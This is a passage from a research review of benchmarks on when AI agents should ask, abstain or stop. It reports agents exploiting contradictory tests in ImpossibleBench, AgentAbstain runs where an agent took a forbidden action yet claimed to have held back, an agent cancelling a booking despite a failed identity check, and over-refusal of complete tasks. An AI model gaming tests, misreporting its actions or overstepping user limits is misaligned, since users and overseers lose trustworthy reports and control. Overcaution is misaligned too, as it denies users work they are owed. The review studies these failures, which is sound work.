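GPT-5.2 asked most often and recovered everything it had lost, while the other models seldom asked and gained little. On the 31 outcome-critical requests, GPT-5.2 went from passing none to passing 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the same requests without asking any questions, so it could often infer or look up the missing information that had stopped GPT-5.2.

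These results support part of the judgment argument, because a model that asked questions could mostly finish the work. They also show how much HiL-Bench's low pass rates depend on its design. The two benchmarks tested different models, but they also differ in the number of gaps, the share of gaps that are blocking, and the rules for answering questions. When a question falls outside the removed details, LHAW's simulated user tells the agent to use its best judgment, which is closer to what a colleague would do.

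Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent adjusts to how valuable its user's time is. On the tool-use tasks, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was ready to answer or that its user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the first user 266 questions and the second 124. Its progress score rose by 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. The questions it dropped were less valuable on average, since it got about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half the questions.

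On the workplace tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of trials when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Vague wording often led agents to make a wrong assumption with confidence, whereas a deleted detail may be easier to notice.

### When the answer arrives

If some gaps appear only during the work, some answers will arrive late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in the work. For 84 of the LHAW requests, they counted how many actions each model needed with the full request. They then ran the shortened request and sent the missing detail in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The agents could not ask questions, so the results show how much the answer helps, regardless of whether the agent would have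 noticed the gap.

Their reasoning starts from commitment, *C*(*t*), the share of an agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing detail. If those actions cannot be undone, the value *V* of an answer at time *t* is limited to

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

An agent that has based 60% of its actions on a guess can gain at most 40% of what the answer was worth at the start. Details about the goal should therefore lose value fastest, because almost every action depends on them. An input, such as a file's location, affects fewer actions, and the agent may find it without asking. The 40% limit assumes that the agent cannot undo its actions, which fits a sent email better than a file in a repository that it can edit again.

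| Missing information | Full request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Software: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Software: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

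On the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much as the full request when it came 10% of the way through the work, but it no longer helped by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models defaulted to JSON. When told early that the user wanted CSV, they produced it. When told at the halfway point, two of the three had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

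On the software tasks, late answers still helped. Agents succeeded 71% of the time when they received the goal 90% of the way through, and 46% when they never received it. Constraints and inputs followed the same pattern. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. The clearest support for that claim in the table is the input row for tool use, where the success rate was 25% with an answer at 90% and 33% with no answer.

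The individual figures are imprecise. Each software row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so one changed outcome moves a figure by three to five points. Scores above those for the full request are probably either noise or the result of a separate message standing out more than the same words in a long description. When a model needed only one action to complete a task, all five messages arrived at the same time, which makes the software results look less sensitive to timing than they are.

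Late answers also waste work. On the software tasks, the average number of early actions that did not appear in the full-request runs rose from 0.7 when the answer came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on the waste, because some of the extra exploration may have been useful.

When the answers came early, at 10%, the software agents did about as well as with the full request, so they could use information they had not asked for. This also bears on the judgment question, because it makes difficulty in using answers a less likely explanation for the poor results on HiL-Bench. However, the agents in HiL-Bench had to combine several answers instead of one or two.

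In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask on workplace tasks, after warning them that details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time and that GPT-5.2 asks too often. Neither conclusion is secure, because every request lacked something, so asking in half the sessions is not obviously too much. They also derived the best time mainly from the tool-use tasks, since the models did so badly on the workplace tasks, even with full requests, that timing made no measurable difference. In their own review of questions on LHAW, Pu and colleagues found timing faults in at most 4% of the runs in which a model asked.

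An agent that finds a conflict 40% of the way through a task cannot ask about it at 10%. Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within the first few actions and ask about inputs during the first half of the work, so that they have time to look for the inputs first. For the accounts export, the agent would ask at the start who will use the file and for what. It would ask whether to use 30 or 180 days as soon as it found both figures, before writing code that depends on either.

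## Experiments in which the right response is to make no change

In most of the experiments so far, a correct change existed, but the agent lacked a detail it needed to make that change. Some requests have no correct change, because the fault or feature they describe no longer exists, their demands contradict each other, or the agent cannot meet them.

If an employee asks an agent to remove "inactive" accounts without defining the word, the agent can finish the job once the user explains what it means. If a colleague already removed those accounts last week, the agent can run the export, see that they are gone and say so without asking the user anything. In this second case, a lack of information can't excuse an agent that edits the code anyway, and a lucky guess can't earn it credit because every edit is unnecessary. Both cases still test whether the agent is willing to stop, since it has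 to find a reason not to proceed and then return the task without the requested patch.

Real projects also receive requests that call for no code change. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) describes a complaint from February 2022 about menu labels in the Brave browser. Nobody answered it until September 2024, when a collaborator replied that Brave had deprecated the feature. Other reports were mistaken from the start. *IssueLighter* (2026) sorts 257 invalid reports by cause and finds that user misunderstanding was the most common cause among the bug reports.

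### Issues that somebody has already fixed

FixedBench, by Gloaguen and colleagues, is a set of 200 issues that have already been fixed. In its easiest setting, the official fix is the latest entry in the project's change history and the tests run without any setup. The agent passes if it leaves the working code alone, though it may add tests or edit comments and documentation.

The experiment covered five models in four harnesses: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. The agents made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases when the issue was their only instruction.

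The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

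Asking for reproduction alone made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini significantly worse. This doesn't show that reproducing a fault is useless, because the third prompt also tells the agent to fix the issue, so an agent that finds no fault is still under instruction to edit. The fourth prompt adds only permission to report and stop, and abstention was 15 percentage points higher for Sonnet and 41 points higher for GPT-5.4 mini.

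Permission to abstain also helped when the evidence was harder to get. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the change history and had the agent install the project's software itself. With the issue alone, abstention fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini; permission raised it to 72.9% and 85.0%. A ready-made test showing that the fault was gone helped less than permission did, raising abstention to 72.7% and 70.0% in the easier setting.

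Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high had no statistically significant effect on its abstention rate, which went from 61.5% to 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8%. The test could not have shown significance with only four values, because even a perfectly ordered set gives a p-value of 0.083 at best. But the increase was also small, at about four points compared with 28 for the best prompt. The main experiment gave 60.5% for the same model at the highest setting, so repeating the experiment may change the result by more than the extra reasoning does.

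### Noticing the fix and editing anyway

Gloaguen and colleagues wanted to know why agents edited working code, so they had a judge model label what Sonnet did in each run. The judge had 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against human labels.

| Share of Sonnet's runs | Issue alone | Reproduce, then fix | Reproduce, then fix or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the issue before editing | 42.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
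| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Left the code unchanged | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |

The last two columns show separately whether the agent detected the problem and whether it acted on it. The agent acknowledged the fix about equally often under both prompts, but left the code alone far more often when it had permission to. Under the reproduction prompt, it acknowledged the fix in 159 of 200 runs and made no change in 131, so in at least 28 runs it acknowledged the fix and still edited the code.

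Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what the agent believes counts as success, not whether it can recognise a fixed bug. That explains the difference between these two prompts, but it is too strong a conclusion for ordinary use. When the prompt contained only the issue, the agent made unnecessary edits in 70 runs and had acknowledged the fix in only about 18 of them. In most of the rest, it probably had not realised that the bug was gone, although the judge will have missed some acknowledgements.

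Abstaining was also correlated with checking the change history, which the agent did in 63.8% of the runs in which it abstained and 31.4% of those in which it edited. Checking plausibly led to abstaining, since the history contained the fix. The researchers also suggest that agents that abstained directed their tendency to act into checking, because they added a test in 69.2% of those runs, compared with 41.4% of the others.

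In 87.1% of the runs with unnecessary edits, the agent fixed a similar problem that nobody had reported. In 47.1%, it made a change with no effect on the program's behaviour, though the judge applied that label more freely than people did. FixedBench counts a harmless tidy-up the same as a change that breaks a function, so its failure rate measures how often agents make unnecessary edits, not how often those edits do damage.

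Developers see something similar in code review, where an agent comments on someone else's change. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) has a category for suggestions about problems that the code already handles. In one case, an agent warned about a possible input problem, and the developer pointed out that the code already checked for it four lines above.

### When the earlier fix was wrong

An agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score on the 200 fixed issues. To detect such agents, Gloaguen and colleagues built a second set of 150 tasks in which the earlier fix was incomplete or wrong. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, wrote these patches, and the patched code still failed the hidden tests. The agent should edit the code in these tasks, so a higher abstention rate is worse.

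| Model | Instructions | Rightly left fixed code alone | Wrongly left partly fixed code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | The issue alone | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | With permission to abstain | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | The issue alone | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | With permission to abstain | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The prompt that worked best on fixed code raised wrongful abstention for both models, although the increase for Sonnet is less certain because its confidence intervals overlap. In every row, the agent was at least as likely to leave broken code alone as it was to leave working code alone. Permission to make no change made the agents more willing to stop but did not help them tell when they should.

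This is why a prompt needs testing on both fixed and partly fixed code. A developer who looked only at fixed issues would have seen a large improvement from permission to abstain and adopted the prompt. An agent handles both situations correctly if it leaves fixed code alone and makes some edit to partly fixed code. If success on one set were independent of success on the other, Sonnet would do both 19% of the time with the issue alone and 15% with permission to abstain. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate would fall from 14% to 6%.

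The prompt did better in a third comparison, on the original bugs with no earlier fix. Sonnet resolved 72.0% of them with the issue alone and 72.5% with permission to abstain, and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 60.8% and 65.5%. The prompt therefore seems safe when nobody has tried to fix the bug, but it becomes risky when someone has changed the relevant code and the agent has to judge whether the change was enough. A reproduction script can mislead the agent in that situation, because it may cover only the case that the earlier patch handled.

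The wrongful abstentions in the second set look worse than they are, because most of the edits that permission to abstain discouraged would have failed. The tasks were hard even without the bad patch, and the two models resolved only 27.3% and 24.4% of them in their original state. With the bad patch in place, they resolved 8.7% and 5.3%, and permission to abstain lowered these rates to 6.0% and 2.9%. Wrongful abstentions could still do harm, because a user who is told that a bug is gone may close the report.

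The hidden tests also don't reliably show whether the code was still broken. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests for behaviour not described in the issue. If GPT-5 nano's patch met every requirement in the issue and failed only such a test, a careful engineer might also have left it unchanged.

### Tests that contradict the request

When a bug has already been fixed, the agent has nothing to do. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives the agent work to do, but the visible tests conflict with the request, so the agent can satisfy only one of them.

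The researchers made two altered versions of each SWE-bench Verified task. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test, so that a function that should return 4, for example, had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so that the tests contradicted each other as well as the request. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. The researchers then ran the altered tests on the official fix and on the untouched code, and discarded any task in which either one passed. This left 349 tasks in each version.

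The check shows that the official fix fails, but it doesn't show that every honest solution must fail. In one Astropy task, the error message is supposed to name a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The original test checks the message for the attribute's name, and the added test checks it for the property's name. A message containing both names would seem to pass both tests, and some users might find it helpful. "Impossible" is therefore slightly too strong a word for at least some of the tasks.

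Zhong and colleagues told agents which side took priority, so the contradiction is not fully a blocking gap either. Agents that found a faulty test were to stop rather than change the code to pass it. The researchers count any pass on these tasks as test exploitation, the main subject of their work.

In the main experiment, the agents could not fully follow the instruction to stop, because the harness reported the failed tests after each submission and let the agent try again, up to ten times. The researchers then let an agent that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. This option reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting version from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

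Much of the two OpenAI models' apparent unwillingness to stop therefore came from a harness that kept prompting them for another attempt. This resembles the FixedBench result, in which agents did better once stopping became an accepted outcome. However, the lower pass rate does not establish how well the models detected the contradictions, because an agent that flagged every difficult task would also pass fewer impossible ones. To guard against this, Zhong and colleagues also ran the original tasks with the same option, and they describe the resulting loss of performance as relatively small.

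An agent can also handle a contradiction sensibly without mentioning it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs in projects whose agent instructions were out of date. The agents fixed nearly every bug and worked around the old instructions in 130 of 133 encounters, but their final messages did not reliably tell the user what was wrong. In 64 of 80 runs with an outdated test command, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests. Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error because it had piped the output through a second command that reported success. Continuing was the right decision in this experiment, but the maintainers still had an instruction file that would mislead the next agent.

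### Missing details and ambiguous actions

FixedBench and ImpossibleBench each test one reason to stop. AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, covers eight reasons, including missing details, conflicting demands, broken tools and risks that appear during the work. It has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. The tasks range well beyond software and include booking flights, processing retail orders, sending email and transferring money, so the results are indirect evidence about coding agents.

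Two of the eight reasons are close to the missing and ambiguous information in coding requests. In one pair, the complete request is to find the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The altered version omits the booking number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes. In another pair, the complete request is to revise an email and save it as a draft without sending it. The altered version says to "finalize" the draft, which could mean to save it or to send it.

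Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy of the 17 models, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | All eight reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 19.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 models | 51% | 39% | 45.7% |

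The models handled missing details better than ambiguous wording. An agent that needs a booking number has a blank to fill, whereas it can act on "finalize" straight away. Pu and colleagues similarly found that vague phrases did more harm than deletions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on missing details but got only a third of the ambiguous-action pairs right, so performance on one kind of gap is a poor guide to performance on another. The individual scores are rough because there are only 39 missing-detail pairs and 30 ambiguous-action pairs, and each model tried every task once.

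Some agents also avoided harm without noticing the ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean saving the draft and did not mention that it could also mean sending it. Nobody received an unwanted email, but the user would not learn about the choice, and the agent's default reading of the next ambiguous word might be more harmful.

Contradictions were even harder for agents. Average paired accuracy was 33% when a request contained incompatible demands and 28% when the evidence conflicted, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. In one task, a location log recorded a user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models that Liu and colleagues examined on this task questioned the log. Several ran a tool that checked only whether the timestamps matched, then reported the data as verified.

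On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the complete versions and abstained on 59.1% of the altered ones. A model that succeeded on the complete version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the altered version. The refusal rate also barely changed with the stakes. The judge classed 63.0% of responses as refusals when the altered task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and 62.0% when it called only for a report. A cautious agent would refuse more often when asked to change something, because a mistaken report is usually easier to correct than a deletion.

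The top score is not a fixed limit on what these models can do. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% in a different harness, where it abstained more often on the altered tasks and completed fewer of the others. Instructions that urged restraint had a similar effect, and lowered Opus's paired accuracy because it declined too many complete tasks.

### Objecting after the action

An agent can notice too late that it should have stopped. One request in AgentAbstain was to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which could leave the traveller without a seat. An accurate description of the problem is of little use by then, so Liu and colleagues check the record of the agent's actions as well as what it told the user.

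In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained, the agent took the critical action but claimed to have held back. Some models did this much more often than others. On altered tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

In software, objecting late matters most after an irreversible step, such as deleting live data. An agent should therefore resolve its doubts before the first such step, which may come well after its first edit.

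Some agents caused no harm only because the environment blocked their actions. One altered task called for a $5 million transfer from a personal account that held less than $5,000. Three models attempted the payment, and the simulated bank declined it. A benchmark based only on the final balance would have scored all three as cautious.

Liu and colleagues also examined tasks in which the reason to stop appears only during the work. In 74% of the failures, the agent had received the crucial information from a tool and proceeded anyway. In 23% the information never came up, and in 3% the agent acted before it could have seen it. They conclude that these are mostly failures of compliance rather than awareness. The figures do not quite support this, because an agent can receive information without understanding it. The models that accepted the impossible journey had also received the locations.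 The labels in FixedBench are better evidence, because they record whether the agent acknowledged the fix.

Some cases clearly show the failure Liu and colleagues have in mind. In one, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless an identity check succeeded, and the tool for that check was broken. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and declined to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times, got an error each time and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never used the tool. It confirmed the traveller's identity from the account record and cancelled, which might have met the rule's purpose but was not what the user had asked for.

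### How to score an agent that stops without a word

In 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took no critical action but did not say anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues score these runs as failures, because the user gets nothing to act on and may assume the job is done. Scoring them as successes would also be reasonable, since the agent did no damage.

Paired accuracy depends heavily on how much credit a model gets for stopping silently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises to 67.0% with half credit and to 74.7% with full credit, which is still the best score. Kimi K2.5 gains the most, going from 33.5% to 57.6%, because it stopped silently in 37.6% of the relevant runs.

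Kimi's result also shows the weakness of giving full credit for inaction. Kimi finished only 64% of the complete tasks, the lowest share of any model, so it probably lacked the skill to reach the critical action on some of the altered ones. When an agent stops without explanation, a grader can't tell whether it decided to stop or got lost. A request for clarification or a stated reason is better evidence of a decision, and it also gives the user a way to continue.

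FixedBench gives full credit to an agent that leaves the code unchanged, even if it never says that the bug was already fixed. This probably inflates the results only a little. When given only the issue, Sonnet acknowledged the existing fix in 90.8% of the runs in which it left the code unchanged. But the judge accepted an acknowledgement anywhere in the record of the run, so a user who reads only the final message may miss it.

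## Evidence from client commissions, recorded sessions and tools in use

Most of the experiments so far began with a complete task that researchers then shortened, contradicted or made pointless. In ordinary work, there may be no complete version. A client describes part of a job and adds the rest in conversation, or a developer sees the first draft and realises what the request left out. Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to reproduce this, some using records of real work, and Anthropic has published data on when its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask.

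### Commissions from paying clients

*SWE-Clar* has 100 tasks based on software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from the client's first request and the later messages, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. The hidden requirements therefore come from messages between clients and freelancers, whereas SWE-RPG took some of its requirements from the finished code.

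The agent first reads the request and the supplied files and questions a simulated client, with no limit on the number of rounds. The researchers then freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it. In one run, the agent builds the software with no further contact and passes the task only if every acceptance test succeeds. In the other, it answers written questions about what the client wants, 512 across all the tasks. A judge model gives one point for a correct answer, half a point for an incomplete one and nothing for a wrong one. The runs have to be separate because the questions reveal information about the requirements, as when asking which cancellations qualify for a refund implies that some do not.

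The nine models passed between 39% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra) of the tasks. Their scores for understanding ranged from 71.8% to 87.5%. The researchers also tested two of the models without the client, giving them every requirement at the start.

| Model | Score | No client contact | After asking | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
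| GPT-5.6 Luna | Understanding | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Understanding | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap in tasks passed for Luna and 52% for Flash. As on HiL-Bench, all-or-nothing scoring makes the effect look larger than it is, since Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without contacting anyone. The tests also assume a particular way of starting the program and specific input and output formats. An agent learns some of these details only from the client, so it could fail over a format that a real client would have let it choose.

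The instructions told every agent to clarify the requirements before coding, so the benchmark measures how well agents use a conversation with a client, not whether they would notice unprompted that they needed one. But agents had to decide when to stop asking, and they tended to stop early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents had partly learned some of the others or could infer them from the files. But Luna passed 26 more tasks when it had all the requirements, so some of what it didn't ask about clearly mattered.

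Misunderstood answers were a smaller problem. Once the client had fully stated a requirement, the models described it wrongly between 2.8% and 6.4% of the time. They could also describe a requirement correctly and then fail to implement it. In one task, Luna explained that malformed data should raise an error and that a valid but empty history should return empty results. But its program first converted its input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty history, so that data raised no error.

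Real clients are less reliable than the simulated client, because nobody checks their messages. A second model checked each of the simulated client's replies before the agent saw it. It sent back 561 of 4,418 drafts, and more than half of those it sent back were wrong.

### Users who reveal their requirements gradually

Freelancers can often settle the main questions before they start, but many people who work with a coding agent explain what they want as they go. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) each reproduce this with a simulated user.

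| Benchmark | Where the user's wishes come from | When the agent learns them | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Interact | 75 complete tasks from three existing benchmarks | One at a time, as the user reviews a plan and then successive drafts | 26.7% of tasks |
| SWE-Together | 109 recorded sessions between people and coding agents | When the agent's progress gives the original user's reason to speak | 63% of tasks |
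| ICAE-Bench | Requirements that a model wrote from 480 open-source projects | In reply to the agent's questions, up to 16 of them | 38.2% of test cases |

The results are not comparable with one another, because the tasks and the scoring differ.

Raghavendra and colleagues based their simulated user on the most common type of user in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions. The simulated user writes short, blunt messages, cares about exact details and keeps adding requirements until satisfied. It can also search the agent's files before replying. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% when it worked with this user, while GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer tasks with the full description and lost only 2.5 points. For the four models with price data, each attempt cost 2 to 3.5 times as much with the simulated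 user.

The stronger agents had often worked out most of what the user wanted before any feedback. One task began with a brief request to improve how OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, imports author records. GPT-5.5 explored the code and wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 for covering the hidden requirements, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan from the same request scored 19. The model that graded the plans was fairly generous, and GPT-5.5 may have remembered the project. Even so, the difference shows how much the size of a gap in a specification depends on which agent reads the code.

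Most of the later failures had other causes. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label what went wrong in 287 failed runs. Coding mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misread requirements or bad assumptions made up 14%. Another 12% were cases in which the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

The user's habit of revealing requirements slowly also explains less of the drop than the headline result suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a plainer simulated user who gave the requirements on request, in fewer than four exchanges on average. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, only four and seven percentage points more, respectively, than with the demanding one. Most of the drop therefore remained even with the plainer user. Perhaps the simulated user lost details when retelling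 the task, or the agents lost track of requirements that arrived in conversation.

Wu and colleagues stayed closer to what real users had said. For each session, they listed the original user's requests and the circumstances that led to each one. A model then played the user and spoke only when similar circumstances arose. Four annotators, asked to tell a real conversation from a simulated one, mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time. But the simulated users conveyed only about three-quarters of the original requests.

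Their measure of how much help an agent needs adds one point for each explicit correction from the user and 0.2 for each hint that something is wrong. Opus 4.8 averaged 1.38 points per task and passed 63% of attempts, while MiniMax-2.7 averaged 2.17 and passed 40%. Stronger models evidently needed less correcting, but this doesn't show that they detected gaps better, because users also correct ordinary bugs. A requirement that the user adds later scores no points, even if a more careful agent would have asked about it. The choice of sessions also limits the result. Wu and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of the 11,260 recordings they started with, favouring clear goals and checkable outcomes, and they acknowledge that their benchmark covers few ambiguous tasks.

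Peng and colleagues withheld the most information from agents, cutting each project's description from an average of 6,764 tokens (short pieces of text) to 276 and asking the agents to build the whole project. Agents recovered between 44% and 74% of the hidden constraints by asking questions. GPT-5.5 recovered more than Opus 4.8 but passed slightly fewer tests.

Allowing more questions helped only up to a point. On 50 of the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of test cases with a limit of eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The pass rate rose much more, from 37.4% to 61.8%, when the researchers put example inputs and expected outputs into the workspace as files that the agent could run. The agent could already have obtained the same examples by asking, so the gain probably came from being able to test its work against them. This result comes from one model on a small set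 of projects, but it suggests that a client who has time for only one reply should send a worked example.

### Requirements that the user has not thought of

In all of these benchmarks, the simulated user knows everything the agent needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, argue that real users often do not. In their main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module to retry payments. The logs show that the timed-out payments usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the request exactly will charge customers twice. The owner has not noticed this, so asking about requirements might never reveal it. They argue that an agent should treat the request as evidence of the outcome the user wants, work out the rest from the project and deliver that outcome. They call this ability "outcome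 alignment".

Annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found that in 56% of them, the user's first message left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements these users added afterwards, 52% could have been inferred from evidence the agent already had. This is the closest thing to a measured split between recoverable and blocking gaps in real work, but it is rough. The evidence includes errors that appeared during the session, so the agent could have inferred fewer of the requirements at the start. The annotators also judged with hindsight, and the other 48% probably include changes of mind as well as blocking gaps.

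Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks, 40 in software and 24 in research, to test whether agents make such inferences. Each task has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover by reading records or running experiments. The user's first request covers at most two of them and often none. If a submission fails, the user reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in total. The table shows the share of tasks on which an agent met all five requirements.

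| Model | Full requirements, one submission | Partial request, first submission | Partial request, after up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |

The eight leading models all lost between 53 and 67 percentage points on the first submission. As in SWE-Clar, the rule that an agent must meet every requirement makes the loss look larger. MiMo met 69.4% of the individual requirements when given the partial request and 94.1% when given the full one.

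Agents often failed to use evidence they already had. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, there were 21 in which the agent ran a test whose output showed the violation but never fixed it, and 25 in which it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. When the user described a consequence, the leading models fixed the requirement behind it in the next submission 45% of the time, and 40% of the time they had still not fixed it one submission later. The most common mistake was to repair the reported case and leave the underlying rule broken.

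Agents told to treat the request as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than agents told to treat it as a complete specification. This comparison overstates the practical benefit of the advice, because the second group was also told to infer nothing, an instruction few developers would give.

Encouraging agents to go beyond the request is risky. Any reasonable owner would want every requirement in these tasks, and the score has no penalty for additions that nobody wanted. On FixedBench, by contrast, agents that edited working code usually did so to fix a similar problem that no one had reported. An agent can safely infer a requirement when the evidence points to one answer and the owner would plainly agree with it, as with double charges. If the logs showed that removing closed accounts made the auditors' import crash, the agent should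 deal with that too. But it could not infer whether "inactive" means 30 days or 180.

### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its clarification requests and for users' interruptions. The most common were as follows.

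| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
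| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent with good judgment would ask more questions on complex tasks, but so would an agent that asked once every fixed number of steps. The largest category, choices between approaches, is also hard to interpret, because such a choice may be a blocking gap or a technical matter that the user expected Claude to settle. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

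New users interrupted about 5% of Claude's turns (a turn is the work between one user message and the next), and experienced users about 9%. If both groups had the same reasons for interrupting, users did so to supply context or a correction in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. This understates how often they had to correct Claude, because many users wait until it finishes before correcting it.

Claude also settles many questions without asking. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model listed the decisions in each of about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which Anthropic defines as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made the other 30%. Some of Claude's decisions must have concerned what counts as a correct result, which is what a blocking gap leaves open. The data do not show how many the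 user had deliberately left to Claude, how many Claude settled by reading the project, and how many it guessed.

The same report describes a typical session as having about four turns, but the SWE-chat sessions in which annotators looked for missing requirements averaged 17 user messages. Users have more chances to add things in a long session, so the 56% figure may be too high for ordinary use.

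### What question tools and planning modes add

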